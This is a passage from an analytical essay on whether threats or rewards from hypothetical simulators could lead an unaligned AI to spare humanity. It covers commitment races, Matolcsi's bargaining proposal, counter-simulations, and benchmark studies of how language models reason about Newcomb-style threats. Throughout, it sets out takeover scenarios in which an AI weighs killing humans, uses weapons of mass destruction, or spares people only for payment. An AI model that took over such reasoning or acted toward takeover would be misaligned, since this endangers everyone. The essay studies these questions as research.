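This gives a critic a reason, which the bare claim that every friendly demander has an opposite did not, to think opposing threats might appear when an AI is known to yield, even if nobody would otherwise have made them. But it doesn't show that the opposing threats would be as strong as the friendly demands, and it works only if some agents would gain from the deaths of humans in another world. Most extorters would probably want something else, such as the AI's planets. An AI could give them what they want and spare humans too, although their demands might eventually use up more of its resources than sparing humans did.

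### Threateners who commit first

A policy of refusing threats works by influencing threateners who haven't yet decided whether to make one. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers what happens when each side tries to commit before the other. He focuses on agents who choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's past bad behavior created their options. He calls them bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough reason to worry about their reputation.

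The simplest example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash. In the same way, an AI might commit to refusing every threat while a simulator commits to punishing every refusal, each expecting its commitment to make the other back down. The simulator then loses 0.5 planets and the AI loses 10.

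Kokotajlo points out that which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not necessarily on which commits earlier in time. Agents in different worlds, who can influence each other only through prediction, cannot bluff and face constant pressure to commit before thinking further. An AI that spends a long time working out what simulators want may discover that they have already decided to punish it, but if it stops thinking early, it may commit to something foolish.

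He describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and doesn't expect disaster by default. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences would very probably avoid commitment races, but others who have worked on the problem disagree. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could resist acausal influence by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025, its author added that he had found a potentially fatal flaw, but still hoped the proposal could stop a small conflict between two commitments from turning into a disaster. Another proposal would add a fixed delay before any commitment became binding, so that each side could withdraw after seeing what the others had done. That might help agents who can observe one another, but a simulator and an AI in another world would each have to predict that the other would wait.

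A simulator who hates AIs that kill their makers might punish them even if doing so deterred nobody. By the definition above, it isn't making a threat. Refusing to give in wouldn't discourage it, so an AI gains nothing by refusing and has to weigh the simulator's probability and stake as before. But ordinary extorters would want to pretend to be agents of this kind. Soares mentions aliens who might claim that evolution made them vengeful, and he isn't sure that an AI should yield even to those who are telling the truth.

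Whether an AI should refuse threats despite such agents depends on how much it would give up by yielding. Suppose it gives up 1 planet each time it yields and loses 10 each time it is punished, and that every potential threatener would threaten an AI that yields. Refusing everyone is then better on average if fewer than one in ten potential threateners would still punish an AI that refuses. If yielding means giving up only 0.01 planet, the limit falls to one in 1,000. So the less an AI would give up by sparing humans, the more confident it must be that refusing deters threateners.

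Oesterheld and colleagues study a way of limiting the harm when a threat is carried out. Suppose an AI makes decisions for Bob, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can give his AI a surrogate goal by making it care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as it does about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the AI refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob isn't harmed. Alice is no worse off, so she has no new reason to resist the arrangement. But Bob's AI may still give in, and Alice has to believe that it really does care about her money.

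### An AI that cannot hold out

An AI that follows causal decision theory will find it hard to refuse threats, because once someone has threatened it, yielding causes the smaller loss. It might foresee that it would yield and rewrite itself to refuse from then on, which would discourage threats from anyone who later inspected its code. But it would see no point in refusing a simulator that had predicted its behavior before the rewrite, because nothing it does now can change a past prediction.

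For an evidential reasoner, the case for refusing depends on whether it already knows it has been threatened. If the AI doesn't know whether anyone has threatened it, its refusal is evidence that simulators predicted it would refuse and left it alone. Once it knows that somebody has, refusing is only evidence that it is about to be punished. Parties in other worlds send no messages, so an AI thinking about them usually won't know whether they have threatened it.

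We can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent AI would reject causal decision theory, because intelligent people still defend it. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus on Newcomb's problem. He argues that versions of it could really be set up, with predictions far from perfect but good enough for evidential decision theory to recommend taking one box. He thinks the rational choice in those versions is to take both.

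### What language models do

Language models are the nearest thing to evidence about how an advanced AI would reason here. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and others published a dataset of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. They found that models with better general abilities, and better scores on questions about decision theory, were more likely to favor taking one box. Epoch AI, which reports results from the dataset as DTBench, says 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers and 130 are about attitudes. Random guessing would score 40% on the 407.

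The pattern has continued in newer models. In results reported later for the benchmark, the correlation between ability and rejecting causal answers was 0.97 among Anthropic's models, but only about 0.55 among OpenAI's. It's unclear why. The models may be reasoning better, or they may have picked up the views of people who write about decision theory online.

Evidential and logical decision theory can disagree about a threat that has already arrived, but few of the questions can distinguish between the two theories. Emery Cooper examined the questions on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer. Excluding some that also tested other things, there were 17, and both theories recommend the same answer on 13 of them. So most of the model's departures from evidential reasoning don't indicate a preference for logical decision theory.

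An informal test in early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, asked seven leading models for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem, and all seven took one box. It then cut the larger prize from $1 million to $1,001. By evidential reasoning, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth about $991 on average and taking both is worth about $1,010. Two models, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both. Grok worked out roughly the same averages but stayed with one box, which doesn't follow from its own arithmetic. One conversation with each model can't show how stable these answers are.

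*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which nine models played the prisoner's dilemma and were told how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with ten trials for each decision. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. As the stated similarity rose, six models went from never cooperating to always cooperating, reaching that point between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated, even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity, but in none at 100%.

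The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs and seldom the total for both players. This fits the idea that they cooperated because they expected the other player to choose as they did. Za, Panos and Čuhel reached a similar conclusion in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, based on more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as they did with a copy. But Kundu and colleagues also found that Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores that were only random noise. A model that trusts such claims without checking them could be easy to manipulate.

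Training can also push a model toward causal reasoning. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6 on games against its own copies. Both players got 1 point if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. The training process sampled 16 answers to each prompt and graded each answer by its average score against the other 15. If half the answers cooperate, a cooperator averages about −0.07 and a defector about 1.07, so training reinforces defection, even though the copies would all score higher if they all cooperated than if they all defected.

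After 70 steps of this, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked directly. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from purely evidential to purely causal, and 2 moved the other way. The experimenters chose a simple setting to make the effect easy to find, and they don't know how large it would be when training commercial models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory, a member of the logical family, in 100 of 100 samples. But in another test, Fable took both boxes until prompted to ignore what most philosophers think, so its answers partly reflect deference to philosophers.

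A model that endorses a theory in conversation may not follow that theory when threatened. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios like David's, mostly to test surrogate goals. In each, they gave the model an ordinary threat, a threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers suggest that the models' training text contains few threats that the target doesn't care about, so the models treat any threat as one that matters.

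The researchers had to add instructions to the prompts to get more varied and sensible behavior before they could test surrogate goals. They also ran much of this work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old. The results do show that a model can appear to have a refusal policy, or to lack one, without having considered what threateners would gain. None of the scenarios involved a threatener that decided whether to make its threat by predicting the model's answer, which is when refusal is supposed to help.

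### Would advanced agents agree not to extort?

If powerful agents shared a norm against extortion, an AI would have fewer threats to refuse. The skeptic in the basilisk exchange thought they might, citing acausal normalcy, Andrew Critch's name for the idea that agents reasoning about one another from afar would settle on fairly ordinary norms. Carrying out a threat usually leaves both sides worse off than they could have been, so agents with very different goals could all gain from a rule against extortion. The skeptic guessed that the agents most eager to extort are a small minority.

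The argument is stronger for threats that fail than for threats that succeed. If David refuses and ScamCo spreads its rumors, both of them lose. But if he pays, ScamCo gains the fee he loses, so it would be worse off under a norm that prevented this. An agent that expected to extort more from others than it lost to them would need another reason to accept the norm, such as the prospect of retaliation.

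The frightened participant, who expected AIs without human values to act together, doubted that such a norm would protect humans even if it existed. Kokotajlo doubts that we can infer much about AIs from the relative rarity of threats and damaging fights among humans. An AI can commit itself to a threat by editing its own code, which makes its threats more credible than a person's, and some AIs may be harder to retaliate against. An AI might also care less about its reputation because it doesn't believe that it lives among other powerful agents who would exploit any sign of weakness.

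Agents who condemn extortion may still disagree about what counts as extortion. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to resist and heavily punish bullying, but use different rules to decide when a demand is excessive. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

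Suppose two AIs have 100 planets to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first can use all of them, and the second can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each AI 50 planets, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second 33. If the first AI asks for 60, its request is modest under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution but bullying under the Nash solution. Kokotajlo's two AIs make their commitments long before they meet and end up in all-out war. An AI and a simulator could disagree in the same way about whether an offer to reward the AI only if it spares humans is a gift or a threat.

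## Testing whether rewards escape the objection better than threats

In the planets example, the calculation gives the same result whether simulators reward an AI for obeying or penalize it for disobeying. But Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) relies on rewards alone, and there are three arguments that rewards withstand opposing demands better. First, an AI that refuses to give in to threats has no reason to turn down a gain. Second, a threat that works uses few of its maker's resources, but a reward that works has to be provided, so fewer parties can offer one. Third, humans value Earth so much more than an AI would value its matter that hardly anyone would outbid them.

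### Turning down threats but accepting gains

An AI refuses threats so that others gain nothing by making them. It has no such reason to discourage people from offering it planets. If it becomes known for accepting rewards, it will get more offers, and it can ignore the ones that are too small.

Ignoring threats helps humans if their friends offer rewards while their enemies make threats. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 0.2 to being in a simulation run by friends, who promise it 10 planets for sparing humans, and 0.15 to being in one run by rivals, who threaten to take away 10 planets for the same act. The remaining 0.65 is the probability that it is in base reality, where it gives up 1 planet by sparing humans. If the AI treats the promise and the threat as fixed, sparing is worth 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 planets on average and killing is worth 0.65, so it kills. But if the rivals foresee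 that it will ignore them and so make no threat, sparing is worth 2.0 and the AI spares. Even if it isn't sure this will work, it does better by ignoring the rivals as long as there is more than a 10% chance that they all drop the threat.

The same policy is disastrous for humans if their friends make threats and their enemies offer rewards, because the AI ignores the threats and accepts the rewards for killing. So a civilization that wants to protect humans in other worlds should promise rewards if it expects AIs to refuse threats.

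A rival can respond by promising rewards too. Killing humans is then worth 1.5 + 0.65 = 2.15 planets to the AI and sparing them is worth 2.0, so the AI kills them. A policy of refusing threats doesn't change that. Bostrom's mugger also got Pascal's wallet by offering a reward. The argument from refusal therefore removes opposing threats from the calculation but leaves opposing rewards in it.

The rule that an AI shouldn't turn down a gain also has an exception, because refusing a small reward might get it a larger one. With no rival, and a probability of 0.2 for the friendly simulator, the AI needs a reward of more than 4 planets. An offer of 4.5 would leave it only 0.1 planet better off on average than killing. If the simulator would pay up to 10, an AI known to reject anything below 7 might get 7, and gain 0.6 on average. But if the simulator has committed to paying no more than 4.5, the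 AI refuses and the humans die, even though both parties would have preferred a deal. Matolcsi's plan makes this less likely, because he wants the payment to be much larger than what the AI gives up.

### Someone has to pay for a reward that works

Suppose again that running a simulation uses 0.1 planet's worth of resources. A simulator with 1,010 planets can run 100 simulations and give 10 planets to the AI in each, if they all obey. If it instead used a threat that every AI gave in to, it would only have to run the simulations. It could then run 10,100 of them, 101 times as many, and the threat would carry correspondingly more weight than the reward.

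The threatener needs something to take away. An AI that cares only about planets outside the simulation may have nothing inside it to lose, so shutting it down wouldn't set back its goals. An AI that cares about its own survival or its reward signal is much easier to threaten without using many resources.

The many-gods objection has to account for the resources that rewards require. Anyone can imagine a thousand simulators who each offer 10 planets for killing humans, but a real simulator would have to own the planets and be willing to give them up. If nobody with planets wants humans killed enough to do that, the AI can ignore those offers. The same is true of offers for sparing humans. Limited resources favor whichever side is willing to give up more, which may not be the side that wants humans alive.

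Promises of rewards are also harder to believe because rewards take resources to deliver, and by the time a friendly civilization can deliver them, it can't change what AIs in other worlds have done. Carrying out a threat after an AI refuses also achieves nothing, but an AI that obeys never finds out whether the threatener would have carried it out.

Matolcsi replied further to the critic who had compared his promise to a child's vow to buy comic books, saying that a child who solemnly vowed to spend one hundred-millionth of his adult wealth on action figures would probably do it. The critic wasn't persuaded, and answered that extra money means less to us as we get richer partly because we run out of good ways to use it. People who spent resources directly on their final goals might always have a use for more, so they would feel the loss of one hundred-millionth more than we would.

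Another reader thought that an AI in this position would put the chance of payment at about one half and still accept. That is right in the planets example with no rival, because a probability of 0.2 and a 50% chance of receiving 10 planets give an expected gain of 1.0 planet, against an expected loss of 0.8. The AI would accept as long as the chance of payment was above 40%, or above 0.4% if sparing humans took only 0.01 planet.

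Doubts about whether rewards will be delivered matter more when there is a rival, even if they apply equally to both sides. With a rival at 0.1 and delivery certain, the net incentive to spare humans was 1.0 planet, more than the expected loss of 0.7. If each side has only an even chance of delivering, the incentive falls to 0.5 and the AI should kill them. If sparing them takes only 0.01 planet from the AI, it should still do so.

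After the discussion, Matolcsi no longer wanted to commit to a specific scheme, because he worried that someone could exploit a rigid commitment for blackmail. He promised instead that if humanity wins and he is alive to see it, he will remember how frightening the earlier period was. Unless a serious new objection has emerged, he will then argue for the scheme and, if necessary, spend a significant part of his own resources on it. This promise is more sensible than an unconditional one, but it gives an AI less assurance.

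A civilization that follows logical decision theory might reward the AI without having promised to, because it would see its decision as determining what AIs elsewhere can predict about civilizations like it. The AI would then have to judge whether future civilizations will reason this way, which is hard to do from one person's statement of intent.

### Would anyone pay more for Earth?

Matolcsi says he would give up a whole galaxy in a world where humans win to save Earth in a world where they lose. An AI that just wants as many paperclips as possible values Earth at roughly the paperclips it could make from one planet. Matolcsi thinks other AIs will rarely care about Earth in particular, because they have nothing here that they want to protect, so he expects humanity to be hard to outbid.

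If he is right, a civilization's attachment to Earth is a reason to expect stronger demands to spare humans, whether it uses threats or rewards. A simulator that values the AI's obedience at 2 planets gains on average from a threat only if the AI yields more than 20% of the time. If it values obedience at 100 planets, and punishing a refusal still uses 0.5 planet, it gains even if the AI yields only about once in 200 times. A civilization that cares a lot about humans is therefore harder to discourage from making threats, just as it is harder to outbid with rewards.

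A rival might bid for Earth without caring about humans. Soares gives the example of an AI in another doomed world that is willing to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclipper will turn its last planet into staples. Suppose the paperclipper can get such an offer for every planet it owns, and values the two planets it would receive as much as two of its own. Leaving Earth to humans then means giving up two planets instead of one. If the friendly simulators have a probability of 0.2 and there is no other rival, the expected loss rises from 0.8 to 1.6, which is still less than the 2.0 the simulators offer.

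If the staple-maker wants only a few planets, the paperclipper can sell it some others and keep humans on Earth without giving up more resources than before. A bidder who wants matter can take it from anywhere, but sparing humans requires preserving Earth, or at least the people on it. The staple-maker's bid therefore threatens humans much less than an equally large bid to kill them would.

Whether humans value Earth this highly is less certain. One reader found the attitude strange, because a friendly civilization that can run simulations this good could ask AIs only to kill humans painlessly, and then recreate the same people itself. Another reader suggested simulating many possible worlds, finding people who are about to die and moving them to safety. With either plan, the civilization wouldn't need to reward AIs for leaving people where they are.

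Matolcsi agreed that arguments like these had made him more sympathetic to total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total well-being. On that view, trading 10 planets for 1 is usually a bad deal. But he said the part of him that simply wants his friends and their children to go on living still had far more than one in a hundred million of the seats in his "moral parliament". Other people may give that part less weight. If friendly civilizations would offer only 3 planets, sparing humans would be worth 0.6 planets on average, and the AI would kill them even without a rival.

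Matolcsi raises a problem with the AI he hopes to bargain with. Because people train AIs on human data, he thinks one could end up with a strong preference about what happens to humans, possibly one we dislike. Such an AI could also win control of a world and become a rival payer. It would be more dangerous to humans than a paperclipper, because it would care about how humans are treated, which is the one thing humanity's friends are trying to buy. We don't know how common such AIs would be.

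### Bushnaq's counter-simulations

In a comment on Matolcsi's proposal, Lucius Bushnaq suggested that an AI which had killed its makers might simulate young AIs and leave them free to pursue their goals. He thought these simulations could be short and crude, as long as they fooled a young AI.

To see his calculation, let *h* be humanity's chance of winning and *s* the number of simulations it runs if it does. Suppose a victorious AI wants its younger self to give friendly simulators a probability of only *f*. When *h* is small, the victorious AI has to run about

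*sh*/*f*

simulations. If humans win in one world out of 100 and run 1,000 simulations there, and if *f* is 0.001, each victorious AI needs about 10,000. The 99 worlds that AIs control would then have 990,000 simulations between them, against humanity's 1,000.

Bushnaq calls this a gross spending advantage for the AI. If preserving humanity takes *c* resources, and simulations use only a small fraction of that, he estimates that humans would have to spend on the order of *c*/*h* on simulations and rewards. If *c* is 1 planet, that is about 100 planets when *h* is 0.01 and about a million planets when *h* is one in a million.

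Matolcsi replied that for the AIs, "the real cost is not running the sims". They would also have to give planets to the AIs in those simulations, and give more than humans do. The same figures show why. If every young AI spares humans, the 1,000 in friendly simulations receive 10,000 planets in all, and the 99 in base reality give up 99. The AIs gain far more than they give up, and adding 990,000 simulations that give nothing either way changes neither total.

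The counter-simulations reduce the chance that a young AI is in a friendly simulation to about one in 1,000. But like any indifferent simulations, they also reduce the chance that it is in base reality, to about one in 10,000. They would work on an AI that obeys the most likely simulator, ignores chances as low as one in 1,000, or values success inside a simulation as much as success outside. An AI that simply adds up planets in the outer world should ignore them.

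To change that AI's mind, the victorious AIs would have to reward killing by offering about 9,900 planets in total, or 100 in each of their worlds. In return, each would keep the one planet that its younger self would otherwise have left to humans. An AI that values planets equally wouldn't give up 100 to keep 1. If each were willing to offer up to 1 planet, humanity would have to offer more than 198 planets instead of more than 99, but this opposition wouldn't make all offers cancel.

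A victorious AI that wants paperclips also has trouble rewarding a younger AI with the same goal. If it hands over 10 planets, the younger AI will turn them into paperclips. The victor would have done that anyway, so the younger AI gains nothing by its own standards. A real reward has to come from planets that would otherwise have been used for something else, as a reward from humans would. An AI that wants staples could offer one, but only by making fewer staples.

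The victorious AI also has less reason to keep its promise than one might expect. By the time it can run the simulations, it already has its planet, and rewarding a simulated AI can't cause its younger self to have taken the planet. Like the friendly civilization, it would need a decision theory that gave it a reason to give the reward even though the outcome was already settled.

Rewards take fewer resources when the young AI wants only to survive, since a victorious AI would need very little computing power to keep a simulated copy running indefinitely. Matolcsi considers an AI that conquers the universe, simulates its own youth many times and grants all the copies eternal life and success. He doesn't know how to reason about this strategy, but he thinks the AI would still do better to spare humans, because sparing them takes few resources and greatly improves its chance of surviving if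 humans are running its simulation.

That is true if the victorious AI lets all the copies survive. If it saved only those that killed humans, it would be offering a reward that was easy to provide and opposed the friendly one. If the two rewards were equally probable, they would cancel, and the copy might kill humans for any small advantage. The difficulty of providing rewards therefore protects humans most when the AI wants an unlimited number of planets, and least when it wants something that anyone can provide.

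Rewards that take few resources to provide cause a similar problem for Matolcsi's hope of getting more than Earth from such an AI. If a survival-seeking AI would hand over its universe for a place on a server, other simulators would want to make that deal too. A reader pointed out that they would compete by offering the AI more, and Matolcsi agreed that this part of his plan probably wouldn't work.

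Bushnaq doubted that either side needed to run so many simulations. He compared the situation to Alice and Bob dividing a chocolate pie that Alice would almost certainly win in a fight. They might agree to give Bob a small slice, in proportion to his chance of winning. Simulating Alice many times in the worlds where he wins wouldn't entitle him to a larger one. On this view, only humanity's chance of winning and the amount it would offer should matter, and humanity might get a billion years, one year or an hour in exchange. Matolcsi said that he was only offering to trade part of the small share humans could expect. Their disagreement is then about how much humanity could get for that part.

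#### A rival with a limited budget

In the planets example, two simulators, each with a probability of 0.2, offered 10 planets for opposite acts, and the AI killed the humans. Suppose the friendly simulator still offers 10, but the rival can't or won't offer that much. Sparing humans is worth 2.0 planets on average in every row of the table.

| Rival's payment | Value of killing if sparing costs 1 planet | Choice | Value of killing if sparing costs 0.01 planet | Choice |
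|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | Kill | 2.006 | Kill |
| 8 | 2.2 | Kill | 1.606 | Spare |
| 6 | 1.8 | Spare | 1.206 | Spare |
| 1 | 0.8 | Spare | 0.206 | Spare |

If the AI gives up 1 planet by sparing humans, the rival has to offer at least 7 to get them killed. If the AI gives up only 0.01 planet, the rival has to offer almost exactly as much as the friendly simulator. A critic therefore has to show more than that the two simulators are equally likely, because a rival that values human deaths at only 1 planet won't offer enough to get humans killed.

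The rival can get around the limit with a threat. If it can give the AI only 1 planet but can threaten it with a loss of 10, and the AI gives in to threats, the threat has the full effect of a ten-planet reward and uses almost none of the rival's resources. Sparing is then worth 2.0 − 2.0 = 0 and killing is worth 0.6. So the fact that rewards use up resources weakens the opposition only if the AI also refuses threats, or if nobody has anything to threaten it with.

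### What a simulated AI would have had otherwise

All this assumes that we can tell a reward from a threat, which is difficult when a simulator has created the AI it wants to influence. Whether shutting down the AI for disobeying counts as a threat depends on the baseline we compare it with. In Matolcsi's scheme, the baseline seems to be that the AI would never have existed. Compared with that, a disobedient AI that runs for a while before the simulator shuts it down hasn't obviously lost anything.

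But suppose historians would have run the same simulation anyway and let the AI live out its plans. If they instead shut it down for killing humans, purely to influence AIs elsewhere, they leave it worse off than it would otherwise have been. The same shutdown can be part of a reward in one case and a threat in the other. Nelson's promise to let a well-behaved copy finish its calculation is ambiguous in the same way.

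The two baselines give the same answer for a paperclipper that counts only paperclips outside the simulation. It has no outside planets whether nobody creates it or somebody creates it and leaves it alone in a simulation. Receiving 10 outside planets is therefore a gain, and losing access to simulated planets isn't a loss. The choice of baseline matters much more for an AI that wants to survive. Under Matolcsi's terms, that AI has at most a 25% chance of survival if it needlessly harms humans, which may be better than never existing but is much worse than being left to run.

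Matolcsi says in a footnote to that 25% that he wants the AI to benefit in every case from having been created, partly so that his bargaining doesn't count as a threat.

Matolcsi makes an exception for an AI that would find its life a constant misery. Such an AI might hate existing but still not want to be turned off, because it is desperate to fill the universe with paperclips. He refuses to create one in a simulation, partly because he suspects it might see the creation of miserable copies as a threat and refuse to give in. This leaves humans unprotected if a miserable AI takes over a real world, because it can infer that no one like Matolcsi is simulating it and kill everyone without fear of missing a reward.

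Soares thinks the answer depends on what the AI cares about. If it cares about the outer world, the number of simulated copies doesn't matter to it. It considers only how many more paperclips there will be if AIs like it accept the offer, and the offer is a trade it can accept or refuse. But if it cares about what its own instances experience, weighted by how many there are and how real, he says it would treat the offer as a threat and ignore it. Its experiences would be better on average if nobody had made the offer, and humans would have no reason to make it to an AI that was sure to refuse.

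A simple case shows what his claim requires. Suppose an AI controls a billion planets in base reality, and humans simulate one equally real copy of it, which will get 10 planets if it obeys and none if it doesn't. An AI that adds up the planets its instances control is better off with the offer, because by obeying it loses 1 planet and gains 10. An AI that averages them is much worse off, because the second instance cuts its average from a billion planets to about half a billion whether it obeys or not. Obeying raises that average by 4.5 planets, but a policy of refusing could prevent the loss of half a billion if it led humans not to run the simulation.

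Soares is therefore right about an AI that averages, but not about every AI that cares about its instances. Even the averaging AI isn't facing an ordinary threat, because creating the copy does the damage whether or not the AI obeys. It still has the usual reason to refuse, which is to stop the simulators from running the simulation. If they would run it anyway, refusing only loses the AI the 4.5 planets.

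One reader granted Soares's point for now, but thought a deal should be possible with AIs that didn't mind being simulated as long as they got, say, a millionth of the universe. Such a deal would work for an AI that wanted a minimum standard of living, but not for one that compared its average with a billion planets. Matolcsi said he was trying to deal with paperclippers, not with AIs that maximize their instances' experience, and that he had never threatened to destroy any paperclips.

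One of Matolcsi's suggestions doesn't fit this policy of leaving AIs better off. The simulators could tamper with an AI's reasoning so that it underestimated humans' chance of winning, which would make the offer work even if that chance really was small. An AI in base reality that knew this couldn't trust its own low estimate. Suppose the true chance of a friendly simulation is 0.05, so that an offer of 10 planets gains the AI 0.5 planets on average and loses it 0.95. If the AI distrusts its estimate and uses 0.2 instead, it will accept and lose an average of 0.45 planets. This is closer to a swindle than a threat, but an AI would have good reason to adopt a policy against it. Matolcsi wasn't sure that tampering with a simulated mind would be ethical.

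### Could the opposing payers reach a compromise?

So far, each side has bid without negotiating with the other. *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander's partly joking April Fools' Day essay, describes how two superintelligences might avoid a conflict. One, from Earth, wants to fill the universe with paperclips, and the other, from the Andromeda Galaxy, wants to fill it with thumbtacks. A war would waste resources, risk total defeat and leave even the winner weak, and there is little point in fighting if both can predict who would win.

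Instead, they could perform what Alexander calls a values handshake. If the paperclipper has a 60% chance of winning and the thumbtack-maker 40%, both would rewrite themselves as a single AI that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This is better than dividing the territory, because the merged AI can use each material for whichever product it suits. It can also act as a single agent when dealing with any third party.

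Alexander then extends the idea to superintelligences in separate universes. Each would work out which others probably exist and what they want, and all would adopt an average of their goals. In his simpler example, one superintelligence spares an undeveloped civilization in its own universe, and in return another turns an uninhabited star into paperclips.

Humanity's friends and enemies could save a good deal by bargaining this way. Suppose each has a probability of 0.2, the friends value human survival at 10 planets for each simulation they run, and the enemies value human deaths at 8. The AI gives up 1 planet by sparing humans. If the friends bid their full 10, the enemies can win by offering just over 7, and they gain less than 1. The friends gain nothing, though they keep their 10 planets because the AI didn't spare humans.

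Both sides would do better if the AI tossed a coin and spared humans on heads. The enemies would get half of what they want, worth 4 planets to them, without giving the AI anything. The friends would also get half of what they want, worth 5, but would have to give the AI a little over 1.5 to make up for the planet it might lose, leaving them a gain of nearly 3.5. Humans would survive in half the worlds where they would otherwise have died.

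The AI is worse off, because it expected 2.0 planets in the bidding war and now expects only slightly more than the 0.6 it would have had with no offers. It might refuse to toss the coin for so little, hoping to get the two sides to bid against each other again.

Parties gain less from a handshake when they want exactly opposite things and care about nothing else. A paperclipper and an AI that wants as few paperclips as possible can't create a mixed goal that pleases both. The friends and enemies of humans gain from the coin toss only because they no longer have to outbid each other. If they also care about other things, they have more to trade. Suppose human survival makes up half of what the friends care about, and human deaths make up 2% of what the enemies care about. Even if a merged AI gives the enemies' goals 60% of the weight, survival gets 0.4 × 50 = 20 points and death gets 0.6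 × 2 = 1.2, so the merged AI spares humans and compensates the enemies in other ways.

The two sides might also find that their aims are compatible. A rival that wants Earth's metal doesn't need anyone to die. One of Matolcsi's readers suggested that an AI could move people to a small space station or a simulation while it took Earth apart, then give them another planet a few thousand years later. Matolcsi would offer a smaller reward for that than for leaving people on Earth. Such a compromise would save people's lives but would not preserve their life on Earth, which his offer was meant to protect.

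Compensating rivals for not bidding against humanity has the same drawback as giving in to threats. If friendly civilizations are known to do this, others may start demanding human deaths just to get the compensation. Those demands would be threats, so a friendly civilization might bargain only with rivals that would have opposed it anyway. It would then have to tell these rivals from the ones making threats, in worlds it can only predict.

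*The Hour I First Believed* goes too far in claiming that every sane superintelligence would join the larger pact because joining is always better than staying out. A superintelligence that could get more by threatening the members than by sharing with them would need some other reason to join, and the members would still have to agree on how to measure each one's strength. Alexander suggests they might give weaker members more than their strength deserved, because they could have been the weak ones themselves. He also expects some members to speak up for the species that created them. Both ideas would favor humans, but a young AI deciding what to do with Earth would have to guess the outcome of these negotiations before it was clever enough to take part in them.

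## Checking whether the rewards on offer cover the cost of sparing humans

In the planets example, Matolcsi made up the figure of 10 planets, and the loss of 1 planet is only a convenient guess. Either could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. If leaving humans alive slows an AI's expansion into space, the AI loses far more than the planet they live on. And if humanity keeps control of AI in very few worlds, the people in those worlds may not own enough to make up for the loss. If the reward is too small, an AI would kill humans even if no rival made an opposing demand.

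### What a year's delay costs

The fastest way to start settling the universe may be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would make it uninhabitable. An AI that left room for humans would take longer to launch its first probes, and because the universe is expanding, it could then reach fewer galaxies. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or about one part in 5 billion of everything within reach. Three galaxies contain billions of stars, so a reward of 10 planets wouldn't come close to making up for the loss.

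The AI loses more by delaying if aliens are also expanding, because they will take whatever it is too slow to claim. Matolcsi thinks the nearest aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since if they were more common, some would already have conquered the Earth. He concludes that the AI would then lose at most one part in 100 million of its resources by delaying a year. This bound is rough, because the AI would lose about three parts in 100 million if aliens surrounded it at exactly that distance, although most would be farther away.

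Matolcsi doubts that sparing humans would delay the AI by even a year. A sensible AI would want to be sure its successors will share its goals before sending out probes it can't call back. It could build its factories on Mars while it worked on that. Some AIs may not care much about a few galaxies at the edge of their reach. If a simulated AI does care, he proposes that the simulators find out how much it expects to lose and give it significantly more.

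He also thinks humanity could provide this much. If the 8 billion people now alive shared a successful future equally, 80 of them would own one part in 100 million of it. Somewhat more than 80 would have to contribute their shares, because humanity may have less than an even chance of winning and the AI should gain from the deal.

### Are living humans a danger to the AI?

One critic thought the main downside of leaving humans alive was that the AI might not win. Every extra year the AI spends on Earth gives someone else a chance to build a hostile AI. If the reward for sparing humans is worth one part in 100 million of a universe on average, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible should kill them whenever this raises its chance of keeping its universe by more than one in 100 million. Killing them could easily make that much difference while they still have armies and computers.

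Matolcsi accepts that the reward may not be enough to make an AI spare humans during the takeover itself. The quickest route to power might involve weapons of mass destruction, and the prospect of a smaller reward wouldn't stop an AI from using them if it was racing against other AIs. He expects it to spare places that don't affect the outcome, such as Papua New Guinea, but not necessarily the United States. He doesn't see how hunting down everyone in Argentina would help the AI once it is secure, and his terms already allow it to stop people from building another AI. The offer therefore protects people who survive the takeover much better than it protects everyone alive beforehand.

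An AI that only wants to survive could tolerate much more danger. In one of Matolcsi's simulations, leaving humans alone would raise its chance of survival from 25% or less to 50%. If it thinks there is a 20% chance it is in such a simulation, this adds at least 5 percentage points to its overall chance of survival. It should therefore spare humans unless those in base reality would have more than about a 6% chance of destroying it.

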